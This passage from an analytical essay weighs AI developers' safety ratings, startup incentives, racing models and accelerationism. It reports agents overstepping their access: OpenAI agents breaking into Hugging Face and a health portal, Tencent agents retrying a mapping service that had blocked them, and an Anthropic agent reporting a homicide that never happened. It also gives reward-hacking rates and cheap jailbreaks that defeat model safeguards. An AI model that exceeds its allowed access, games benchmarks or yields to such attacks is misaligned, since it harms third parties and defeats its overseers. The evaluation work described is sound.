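The evidence on xAI shows what goes into a low score. For risk assessment, the reviewers looked at what xAI had published about Grok 4.1. xAI reported tests of biological and chemical knowledge, two cyber benchmarks, and tests of dishonesty and sycophancy. Grok 4.1 did worse than its predecessor on the dishonesty and sycophancy tests. xAI also tested a version of the model with the safeguards removed, which is good practice. But it assigned the model no risk level and reported nothing about whether the model could speed up AI research. Nor did it report a human uplift trial, in which people attempt a harmful task with and without AI, although no company had run one on its flagship model under review.

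Anthropic's entry for Claude Opus 4.7 is far longer. It describes how eleven experts in biology and chemistry probed the model for help with weapons, and how the UK AI Security Institute ran a simulated attack on a corporate network. The panel gave Anthropic a C+ in this domain, xAI a D- and Mistral an F. Mistral's entries for dangerous-capability tests, the methods behind them and uplift trials all read "Not Mentioned".

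In the other five domains, xAI's grades rest on the following:

- Current harms, F: users reportedly generated sexual abuse material of children on a mass scale with Grok, and used it to undress people in pictures.
- Safety frameworks, D: xAI has a framework with some useful analysis of threats, but it gives nobody clear authority to stop a release.
- Existential safety, F: the panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.
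- Governance, F: xAI has not published a whistleblower policy.
- Information sharing, D: xAI has released some of the standing instructions it gives its models, but no document describing how they should behave.

Taken at face value, these six letters average 0.45, but the published score is 0.65. The Institute seems to round averages down to the next letter, so an F can mean any average below 0.7. Even with that rounding, the three domains where xAI did better than an F can't account for the whole score, so at least one reviewer must have given xAI a passing grade in a domain where the panel's average was an F.

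The grade for current harms is based mainly on harm that people outside the company observed. The other grades depend largely on documents or their absence. If xAI had run thorough tests and kept the results private, the panel would have given it much the same grades.

### Do the grades measure care or disclosure?

Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, and they have the four lowest scores. If answering were unrelated to the score, this would happen by chance one time in 126. Answering the survey also counts towards the score, but its direct effect must be small. With equal weights, it would make up a sixtieth of the overall score, and raising its grade from an F to an A would add 0.07. That would put Alibaba ahead of Z.ai and lift xAI from an F to a D-, but no other company's place would change.

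The survey matters more as a source of evidence for other indicators. Almost half its questions are about whistleblowing, and Meta and Google DeepMind gave details in their answers to these that they had not published. But answering does not guarantee a good grade. Z.ai answered and got an F for governance, while Alibaba did not answer and got a D-.

Companies may also score higher for agreeing with the publisher. They can gain credit by endorsing an October 2025 statement, organised by the Institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The direct effect is again at most about 0.07 with equal weights. The Institute also marks companies on whether their leaders acknowledge catastrophic risk and support safety laws, so a company that sincerely thought the danger remote would lose marks for saying so. Existential safety makes up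 a sixth of the total, although the Institute concedes that the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address it.

Agreement with the Institute has very little effect on the ranking. If we drop the two domains where agreement counts most, existential safety and information sharing, and average the letter grades in the other four, Alibaba overtakes Z.ai and every other company keeps its place.

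How much companies disclose probably has a large effect on the gaps between their scores. Scores for current harms depend least on what companies publish, because outsiders can run the benchmarks and the press reports the incidents. In that domain, OpenAI leads Alibaba by only about 0.3 points, compared with 1.4 overall, and Meta, which ranks fourth overall, falls behind both Alibaba and Z.ai. This is not conclusive, because a model can do well on everyday safety benchmarks even if its developer never tested whether it could help make a weapon.

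Some of the difference in disclosure comes from the law. The Institute itself notes that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model. China requires security assessments before deployment, but no binding national rule there explicitly covers frontier risks. An American company's published assessment is therefore partly evidence of compliance. It is still useful because outsiders can find mistakes in a published test.

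The Institute also admits that it could not assess how well companies protect their weights from theft, because they rarely disclose it. Anthropic's C+ therefore does not show whether its security would stop a criminal syndicate or only an amateur.

### Weakened pledges to pause

Leading developers once promised to stop if their models became too dangerous for the protections available. The Institute's report finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own. Anthropic's framework now commits it only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Google DeepMind has in effect dropped the commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

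Four conditional promises together guarantee very little. If each firm promises to take strict precautions if the others do, all four keep their word whether everyone takes precautions or nobody does. The companies can defend making their promises conditional with the argument about less careful rivals that Häggström examines, and a promise that nobody expects a firm to keep is worth little anyway.

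The same companies have started to speak in favour of restraint. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said he would support a pause. They say that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop together on terms that everyone could verify. The proposals don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

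In a comment published with the web edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Russell says companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe. The changes in the frameworks don't seem to support a claim that strong. A conditional pledge leaves open what a company will do, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident.

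The grades barely reflect the retreat. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ in the winter edition to B- in the summer one, even though one reviewer thought its policy change had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The panel seems to have rewarded detail, since it judged Anthropic's framework the most complete in its definitions, thresholds and provisions for outside review. That makes the grade less useful to someone who mainly wants to know whether a company would stop.

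### Other ratings based on documents

SaferAI, a research nonprofit, rates companies' published safety frameworks in depth. The Institute took its safety-framework indicators from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, though its own reviewers did the scoring. Low marks from both for a company's framework are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than two. Neither rating can show whether a company follows its framework when a release is late.

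At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers pledged to write such frameworks. Anyone can check fairly easily who signed and who has published one. By the Institute's count, five of its nine companies have a framework, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai do not. Publishing one is a fair test of whether a company that signed keeps an easy promise.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, first published in October 2023, scores how much developers disclose about their models. It is designed to measure transparency, so a company could score well by honestly describing poor precautions. Ratings also go out of date. When the Institute wrote its report, AI Lab Watch, a widely used tracker by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, had last been updated in September 2025, so it covered none of the events of 2026.

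SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, took a narrower approach and counted the models that had a published safety result. The Indian Express reports that the firm looked at 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and found a result for 31 of them (3.6%). Nine of the 31 had the result available at or before launch. The result had to be for that specific model, and general statements that a company had tested a model or trained it to be safe did not count.

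According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the count behind the 3.6% figure includes 116 research models, and SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. A company that tested only its largest model and also released nine smaller versions would score 10%. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies' safety by these rates, because companies name and divide their releases differently. It gave no comparable figure for American developers, who also release minor versions, so the count cannot be used to measure how much worse Chinese disclosure is.

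The Institute also found that, however versions are counted, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. According to the Institute's evidence, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each done so.

Some testing happens in China without reaching the public. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes CAICT, a research body affiliated with the Chinese government. In July 2025, CAICT released evaluations of 15 models from three companies. Its tests have found high risks in Chinese models, but it anonymises most of the results. Chinese officials and companies may know much that outsiders don't, but anonymous results put no public pressure on the companies that made the models.

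### Testing the models directly

Outsiders can also test the models themselves instead of relying on a company's account of its own work. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tried to defeat the safeguards on four leading models with publicly documented attacks. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held throughout, even though FAR.AI spent more than $14,000 trying to break them. The safeguards on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 failed against attacks that cost less than $300 to find and worked on most harmful requests in a given field.

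The Institute's panel graded Google DeepMind on the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and gave it a C+ for risk assessment, the same grade as Anthropic and OpenAI. That domain covers how well a company looks for dangerous capabilities, so a company can do well in it and still have weak safeguards. Google might reply that its own tests had placed the model below its danger thresholds, so strong safeguards were not yet necessary. That defence would be reasonable if the thresholds were right and the tests found everything the model could do.

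Gray Swan, an AI security startup, compares models on 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for two Anthropic models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two other Google models did best on a benchmark that measures resistance to malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads. Attacks against them succeeded 2.3% and 2.5% of the time.

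Models from one company can come last on one test and first on another, so a company's overall grade is a poor guide to any particular model, and a test of one model is weak evidence about the company's character. Gray Swan's independence looks credible, because an Nvidia model had the worst published result on hidden instructions, at 94.3%, even though Nvidia helped develop 12 of the benchmarks.

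Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another index on 1 December. It scores how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones of the same kind, since a model that refused everything would be safe but useless. The company tested closed models through their developers' own services and ran open-weight models locally without added filters, as a malicious user would encounter them. Such a user could also retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing, so the scores of open models are probably still too high. For now the index leaves out deception, manipulation and malicious use of tools. It measures what a model will do for a malicious user, and provides little evidence of how carefully the developer tests or contains the model before release.

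### Ratings and the incidents of 2026

The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so later events offer a rough test of its grades. At first sight the grades do badly, because the most serious disclosed incidents involve the two highest-rated companies. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health portal. An Anthropic agent reported a homicide that had not happened.

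The Tencent case came to light differently, through a report by Swarmchasers, a group of independent researchers, which the Indian Express describes in *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*. Between 28 September and 8 October, agents running on Tencent's cloud service repeatedly tried to get information from Amap, a mapping service owned by Alibaba, after it had blocked their routine requests. They were looking for details such as which entrance most visitors to a zoo use. Swarmchasers recorded 2,818 attempts, most of which failed, and found no evidence that the agents had breached Amap's main defences.

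Tencent acknowledged the incident two days after the report. It said it had been using the agents to evaluate other companies' models, that its own Hunyuan models were not involved, and that it had found no deliberate targeting. It also promised tighter network controls and monitoring. TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* points out that the agents were looking for data that only Amap displays. If Tencent wrote tasks that required this data, it should have expected trouble, and the episode was careless in the same sense as OpenAI's, though with far smaller consequences.

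This appears to be the first such incident that a major Chinese company has acknowledged, and it did so only after outsiders published the evidence. Other such incidents have probably happened.

The number of publicly known incidents depends on how many occur, how many the developer notices and how many it discloses. Suppose one developer's agents cause ten incidents in a year, of which it notices eight and discloses six. A second developer's agents cause twenty, of which it notices four and discloses one. Judged by disclosed incidents, the first developer would look six times worse, although its agents caused half as many.

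Differences in capability also distort the comparison. Breaking into a well-defended company takes a very capable model, and the best-rated firms have the most capable ones. A developer with a weaker model may be just as careless and never have an incident on that scale. Differences in how much companies test distort the comparison as well, because both the Hugging Face and Tencent incidents happened during evaluations. A company that tests more has more chances to notice a danger, but also more chances for a poorly contained test to go wrong.

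For these reasons, the incidents don't show that Anthropic and OpenAI are less careful than Mistral or DeepSeek, though they do show that a C+ doesn't guarantee safety. The panel's written criticisms were a better guide to what happened in July than its letter grades. Before the incidents, it had criticised the leading companies for examining the risks of internal use too little, and had noted that outside testing of OpenAI's model finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

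A fairer comparison may be possible soon. If the 4-to-7-month lag AISI measured in hacking ability holds, then between November 2026 and February 2027 Z.ai and DeepSeek will have models comparable to those of July 2026. If outside researchers then find that higher-rated and lower-rated companies have similar rates of serious incidents for the amount each company uses its agents, the Institute's grades will look much less informative about how careful the companies are.

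### Judging an actor that no index covers

The nine companies the Institute rated do not include ByteDance, Tencent, Moonshot, MiniMax or any smaller developer. A sensible starting assumption is that an unrated developer would score below 0.9, about the middle of the nine scores, because the Institute mostly chose frontier companies, which attract more scrutiny and have more staff to spare for safety than most others do. Specific evidence should then raise or lower that estimate, starting with what the developer published about a particular model before releasing it.

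Silence about testing should count against a developer, but less so where developers rarely publish their results. Suppose half of all developers test properly and the rest publish nothing. If 80% of the testers publish their results, a silent developer has a 17% chance of having tested. If only 20% publish, which may be closer to the truth in China, the chance is 44%. The Institute's reviewers faced the same difficulty with whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found nothing to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation either. The absence of such reports deserves little weight when a company's staff have no safe way to complain.

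A developer's response to bad news often reveals more about how careful it is than what it publishes about itself. Tencent replied to the Swarmchasers report within two days and named the controls it would strengthen, which is a modest point in its favour. It would count for more if outsiders later confirmed that the controls worked. ByteDance announced a new unit for model and agent safety in the same week, but such a unit is easy to announce and is little evidence of care until it delays or changes a release.

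A developer that publishes its weights needs to be more careful before release than one that can still correct a mistake afterwards. Outsiders can at least test an open-weight model thoroughly without the developer's permission.

According to SemiAnalysis, none of the Chinese developers, including Moonshot, had published dangerous-capability tests across all three areas for a frontier model. On Gray Swan's test of hidden instructions, attackers succeeded against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7% of the time, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Moonshot also publishes its weights, and its earlier Kimi K3 did not refuse to help government testers with exploits. This evidence would probably put Moonshot between Mistral and Z.ai on the Institute's scale. The estimate is rough and should rise substantially if Moonshot publishes a full set of dangerous-capability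 tests before its next release and withholds the weights when the results are bad.

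## Startups short of money or computing power

Moonshot competes with companies that have far more money and chips, and most AI startups are in the same position. A startup wants to survive until its next funding round, which often means showing investors a better model soon. It can't train the best models, but it may be able to train one that is several months behind, or distil one from a leading company's model. It may also skimp on safety, because testing takes up staff and chips and delays the release, and nobody notices when it prevents an accident.

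### When a firm cannot pay for the harm it causes

The owners of a limited company can lose no more than they invested in it. Suppose a startup with $50 million in assets has a 10% chance of a success worth $1 billion. Rushing the release would raise that chance to 15% but add a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm.

| | Expected effect on the firm | Expected effect on society as a whole |
| --- | --- | --- |
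| Higher chance of success | +$50 million | +$50 million |
| Added chance of harm | −$0.5 million | −$100 million |
| Total | +$49.5 million | −$50 million |

These figures are invented, but the two columns differ whenever a firm can cause much more harm than it can pay for. In this example, rushing is worthwhile unless the firm has at least $5 billion to lose. A startup that will go bankrupt anyway unless the release succeeds has even less than $50 million to lose.

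Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) describes a test of it in the Texas oil industry. In 2001 Texas began to require drillers to buy insurance against damage beyond their own assets. Small drillers' violations of water-protection rules then fell noticeably, while large drillers' violations hardly changed. The worst small drillers left the market and many others produced less, so better practice accounts for only part of the fall in violations. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

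In the example above, a fair premium for the full $10 billion would cost the startup $100 million, so rushing would lose it $50 million. However, the Texas insurers could look up a driller's safety record, while nobody has a comparable record from which to work out that an AI release carries a 1% risk.

A rich company can put itself in a poor one's position by placing a risky project in a subsidiary. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel studied a 1998 Supreme Court decision that gave some American parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. Toxic emissions by the affected subsidiaries rose by 5–9%, apparently because they spent less on pollution control. Akey and Appel trace the increase mainly to less solvent subsidiaries.

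Limited liability can't explain every difference between small and large firms. No company could pay for a disaster that killed millions of people, so even the largest developers are judgment-proof for the worst outcomes.

### Racing

A firm that would bear all the harm from an accident might still skimp on safety for fear of losing to a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between $n$ teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and $1 - e$ if a rival's AI works, where the "enmity" $e$ measures how much a team minds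 losing.

In equilibrium, no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. The result depends on what the teams know:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, every team chooses $s = \mu/(en)$.
- If each team knows only its own capability $x$, it chooses $s = x/(en - e + 1)$, so weaker teams take more risk.
- If everyone knows everything, the strongest team wins and chooses $s = \Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the second team.

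Safety can't exceed 1 in any of these cases. The formulas give the following chances of disaster when $\mu = 2$:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

A poor startup would usually be one of the weaker teams. When teams know only their own capability, it takes more risks than the others, but it also loses, and only the winner's safety matters. The startup does more damage when everyone's capability is public. With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If a startup closes the gap to 0.2, perhaps by distillation, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster doubles to 80%, even though the startup has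 released nothing.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, drops the assumption that only the winner's AI matters. In his model, every player develops a product and chooses how tightly to restrict it. The least restricted product determines the risk of a catastrophe, which hits everyone. If none occurs, players with looser restrictions are more likely to win, and $\alpha$ measures how decisive that advantage is.

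In every pure-strategy equilibrium (one where nobody chooses at random), all players choose the same level of restrictions. A player that is more careful than the loosest one can relax its restrictions and improve its chance of winning without making a catastrophe any more likely, so it will. The player that values winning most sets the common level. Maximum recklessness by everyone is always one of the equilibria, but there may be safer ones. In a worked example where risk rises in proportion to looseness, Polborn finds that the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

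$$P = \left[1 + \frac{N^2}{N-1}\cdot\frac{1+\pi/N}{\alpha\pi}\right]^{-1}$$

where $N$ is the number of players and $\pi$ is the value of winning to the keenest player, divided by its loss in a catastrophe. Suppose winning is worth a tenth of what a catastrophe would cost. With $\alpha = 3$, the risk is 6.7% for two players and 4.5% for five. With $\alpha = 30$, it is 42% and 32%.

In Polborn's model, the danger is therefore greatest with two players, as long as $\pi$ is no more than 1, whereas Armstrong and colleagues usually find that extra teams add danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's own recklessness hurts it only if it wins, and it wins less often when it has more rivals. In Polborn's, a player's recklessness can kill that player and everyone else no matter who wins, and extra rivals make it less likely that a little more recklessness would win the prize. Polborn's assumption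 seems closer to the truth for open-weight releases, where any one product could cause the harm.

If Polborn is right, firms would tie in a ranking by safety precautions, and making one firm more careful would not lower the risk while the others stayed the same. It would therefore be more useful to find out which firm most wants to win than to look for the least careful one. Removing the most eager firm would help only to the extent that the next most eager was more restrained.

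Limited liability could make a startup the player most willing to risk a catastrophe. If the prize is $1 billion and a catastrophe does $10 billion of damage, $\pi$, the prize divided by the loss, is 0.1 for a firm that would bear the whole loss. If the owners can lose only $50 million, $\pi$ is 20. With two players and $\alpha = 3$, Polborn's formula then gives a 58% risk instead of 6.7%, because the richer rival relaxes its own restrictions to match. This extension of his example applies to disasters that mostly hurt other people, since owners who expect to die have more than their investment to lose.

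Actual developers are not equally careful. The Future of Life Institute's scores are far apart, and differences in disclosure probably don't explain the whole gap. Polborn allows for such differences, since players that value winning much less than the most eager player may stay more careful if pushing ahead costs money. A startup with few chips faces that kind of cost, so its lack of computing power may restrain it even if a shortage of money has made it reckless.

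Time pressure also matters. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continuously choose their speed and face a risk of disaster whenever the better model gets ahead of safety research. The firms are more likely to hold back if they care more about future profits, and a startup with six months of cash has little reason to care about profits in five years. Results on secrecy conflict. Armstrong and colleagues find the least danger when teams know nothing about one another, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes related work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

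Laboratory evidence for these models is thin. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people race in pairs, choosing between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also paid more, but each added to the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Neither of their main preregistered predictions held up. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference, and players' general risk appetite did not predict their choices.

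In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 players, the clearest pattern was imitation, with the odds of a player making an unsafe move roughly 80 to 90% higher after a rival had made one. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, was weaker. It applied when both players had just moved safely, and it was just statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). The experiment is therefore better evidence that carelessness spreads between competitors than that those who fall behind start it.

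### Financial distress and safety in other industries

Airlines provide some of the best data because accidents are hard to hide. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986. Airlines with operating margins 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher had 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. For a typical carrier in the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate falls slightly short of the usual standard of statistical significance, but it grew larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own average, which makes it less likely that good management explains both the profits and the safety.

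The effect seemed strongest among small carriers, which startups resemble, and Rose found no clear effect on accidents among large ones. Her accident data were too sparse to establish that the two groups differed, but the difference was clearer for less serious incidents. When margins were one percentage point higher, small carriers reported 4–8% fewer incidents, while large carriers reported more, perhaps because airlines differ in how readily they report them.

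Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied American workplace injuries from 2002 to 2009. When a firm's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation, its injury rate the next year was higher by 5.6% of the average. Since badly run firms may have both more debt and more injuries, Cohn and Wardlaw also compared firms affected by three sudden changes in cash with similar unaffected firms. The changes were a 2004 tax holiday on foreign profits, the financial crisis and large swings in the oil price. The results imply that a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow would cut injuries by about 8 to 12%. Other explanations are possible, but they would have to account for all three events, which were largely unrelated.

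Some studies, however, suggest that firms under financial strain can be safer. Cohn and Wardlaw cite one by Filer and Golbe in which firms with more debt had fewer safety violations, although its sample was small and it measured inspectors' findings rather than injuries. Peter Madsen of BYU studied 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 and found that accident risk was highest when an airline was close to its profit target. According to the university, each 10% departure from the target in either direction was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. If AI companies behave the same way, a startup that nearly has the result it needs to close a funding round may be riskier than one far below its target.

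Most of these effects are small, and they come from mature industries with strict rules, where injuries raise a firm's own costs. AI startups may cut safety more sharply, since most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Even so, a 12% change in injuries gives little reason to think that a shortage of money alone makes a careful company reckless.

### The startups themselves

The table gives rough judgements of how far four explanations might account for each company's thin safety work. Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters, and Stability AI, which makes image generators, are earlier examples.

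| Company | Lack of money | Lack of computing power | Strategy | National rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral | Unlikely: it raised €1.7 billion in 2025 | Minor: it can buy American chips | Likely: its leaders play down the risk | Unlikely: EU rules are fairly strict |
| DeepSeek | Unlikely: a hedge fund financed it | Possible: export controls | Possible: it puts open release first | Likely |
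| Moonshot | Possible: it depends on investors | Possible: export controls | Possible: it puts open release first | Likely |
| Z.ai | Possible: large losses | Likely: it is on a US export blacklist | Less likely: it does some safety research | Likely |
| MiniMax | Possible: large losses | Possible: export controls | Possible: it depends on consumer apps | Likely |
| Character.AI | Possible: little revenue, though it raised $150 million in 2023 | Possible: millions of free users | Likely | Likely: few rules covered companion chatbots |
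| Stability AI | Possible: heavy spending, little revenue | Possible | Likely: open release was its stated purpose | Likely: few rules covered open image models |

Z.ai and Alibaba have almost identical index scores, although Z.ai lost several times its revenue in 2024 and Alibaba is one of the richest technology companies in the world. This suggests that money is not the main constraint. The Future of Life Institute describes Z.ai as more open than other Chinese developers and credits it with some safety research and preparation for incidents. It also criticises the company for leaving the dangers of highly advanced AI entirely to government guidance, which the institute's reviewers call "complete passivity".

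National rules explain the Chinese companies' low disclosure rate better than lack of money does, since none of China's binding rules explicitly covers frontier risks. China's AI Safety Governance Framework lists risks such as models that deceive evaluators or acquire resources without permission, but The Indian Express reports that it imposes no mandatory duties linked to a model's capability. The 3.6% disclosure rate is also weak evidence about the effects of lacking money, because SemiAnalysis pooled startups such as Moonshot and MiniMax with Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

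Mistral is well funded and works under the EU's rules, but it came last in the Institute's scoring. The Institute says that Mistral's leaders consistently play down frontier risk and sometimes dismiss it. The European Commission was due to gain the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, two months after the Institute stopped collecting evidence, so Mistral's next score will be a better test of whether the EU's rules work.

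A shortage of chips is a weak excuse for publishing no tests at all. Running 100 of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks with DeepSeek's V4-Pro would cost about $120, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a model. Building the simulated networks and hiring people who can interpret the results costs much more, and human uplift trials are expensive. A shortage of money or chips could explain why a startup runs no uplift trials or has poor security against theft, but it hardly explains the lack of a written safety framework.

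The earlier cases also involve strategy. Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with a safety filter that users could switch off. Two months later it announced $101 million in new funding, which the release had probably helped to attract. The company may therefore have released the weights partly because it needed money, though its serious financial troubles came later. It did take some care with an open release in November 2022, removing explicit images from the training data.

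One of Character.AI's founders had said that large companies found products like its chatbots too risky for their brands. This is close to the limited-liability argument, because a startup has little reputation to lose. In February 2024 a 14-year-old user killed himself, and his mother's lawsuit alleged that the company's chatbot had contributed to his death. The company announced more protections for minors when the case became public, and in late 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations. The case shows that a startup can face serious allegations of harm without a frontier model, and that a lawsuit can change its behaviour.

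### Laws that exempt small developers

Several laws place their main duties on large companies:

- California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. Smaller ones above the computing threshold must still report critical safety incidents and publish basic information about new models.
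- New York's RAISE Act, as amended, also uses a $500 million revenue threshold.
- Illinois's SB 315 uses the same figure.
- The EU's AI Act has no revenue threshold for the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and requires the developer to test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate models below that level.

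At the chip price assumed above, reaching California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, and reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ costs about $14 million. Training Kimi K2.5 took a little over half the EU threshold and about a seventeenth of California's, so a startup could train a comparable model without reaching either, whatever its revenue. If the computation needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, a model that takes 8×10²⁵ FLOP today would take only 10²⁵ in two years, and increasingly capable models would fall below fixed thresholds.

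Lawmakers have a reasonable case for exempting small firms, because compliance costs burden them most and rules that only large firms can afford would protect those firms from competition. But the case depends on small firms being unable to build dangerous models, which distillation and cheaper training make less certain. Limited liability is also a reason to think small firms need outside rules more than large ones do. A better exemption would depend on what a model can do, and could excuse small developers from paperwork while still requiring a few inexpensive tests.

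### Reasons to worry less, and warning signs

Poor startups are less worrying mainly because they train weaker models. Open-weight models are about 4 to 7 months behind the leading models at hacking, so richer firms will usually be the first to build a model with a new dangerous ability, which gives defenders some time to prepare. This is less reassuring when a startup publishes its model's weights, because it cannot take them back.

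Customers can also demand safety. A bank has good reason to reject Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did badly on Gray Swan's test of hidden instructions. But customers mainly want protection for themselves, and the same bank gains little from a test of whether the model could help a stranger make a biological weapon. Investors may fear a scandal, but financial backers can also make a company less safe. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that when firms break the terms of their loans, pressure from creditors to cut costs leads to more workplace injuries.

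An assessor without access to a startup's internal records can still look for several warning signs:

- The company brings forward a release to coincide with a funding round, a stock-market listing or a rival's launch.
- It publishes detailed capability scores on release day but no dangerous-capability results, even from cheap tests.
- It publishes the weights immediately, without first giving outside testers or a limited group of customers access.
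- Safety staff leave and it does not replace them, while it continues to hire researchers.
- It has less than a year's cash left. Z.ai and MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong, so their accounts show this.
- It runs a risky product through a subsidiary with few assets and no insurance.

None of these proves carelessness, and a poor startup that delays a release because of a bad test result deserves more credit than a rich one that does the same. On present evidence, a shortage of money or computing power makes startups somewhat less careful, but strategy and national rules matter more. That judgement would be wrong if startups regularly started publishing thorough tests soon after raising large sums, while their leaders and the laws stayed the same. Mistral's record since its 2025 funding round supports the judgement.

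## Founders who reject safety constraints on principle

Some founders can afford safety work but oppose it because they think slowing AI down does more harm than good. Accelerationism is the view that AI development should go as fast as possible, with few or no safety constraints. Its best-known form is effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces e/acc to a May 2022 post by a Twitter user who called himself Beff Jezos. Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a co-founder of the chip startup Extropic, according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024). Roose, in *The Automation Race* (2023), describes e/acc as a cheeky response to effective altruism, a movement for data-driven charity that had come to worry about AI.

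Accelerationists make at least four claims: that growth is good in itself, that delay kills people, that regulation concentrates power, and that nobody has shown AI to be catastrophically dangerous. A founder can believe one without the others, and how careful he is likely to be depends on which he believes.

### Growth and energy

Verdon and a co-author known as bayeslord base their argument on physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). They say that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more of the energy flowing through it. They infer that the universe favours futures that turn more usable energy into entropy, and they see life, intelligence and capitalism as increasingly effective ways of doing so. They conclude that people should help the process along and follow the "will of the universe".

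The physics supports much less than this. One theorem behind their argument compares the probability of a process with that of the same process running backwards:

$$\frac{P_{\text{forward}}}{P_{\text{backward}}} = e^{\Delta S/k}$$

Here $\Delta S$ is the entropy produced and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. Changes that produce a lot of entropy are therefore very hard to undo. The theorem doesn't rank possible futures or make any of them good. A comment under the *Notes* describes an imaginary doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because her body would return nutrients to the ecosystem. According to a contributor to *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, supporters answer such objections by saying that it is pointless to fight the universe. But an inevitable outcome would also happen without their help.

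The investor Marc Andreessen makes a better argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He says growth can come only from population, natural resources or technology. Since populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, he argues, lasting growth has to come from technology, and without growth people end up fighting over a fixed amount of wealth. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors capture only about 2% of the value they create. That is a good reason to encourage invention, but developers may also bear only a small part of the harm they cause.

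Valuing growth is also a reason to be careful, because human extinction would end growth, while a safety measure that delays it by a year loses only that year. Someone who cared only about growth should accept quite a long delay to lower the risk of extinction slightly, unless they expected machines to continue that growth without people.

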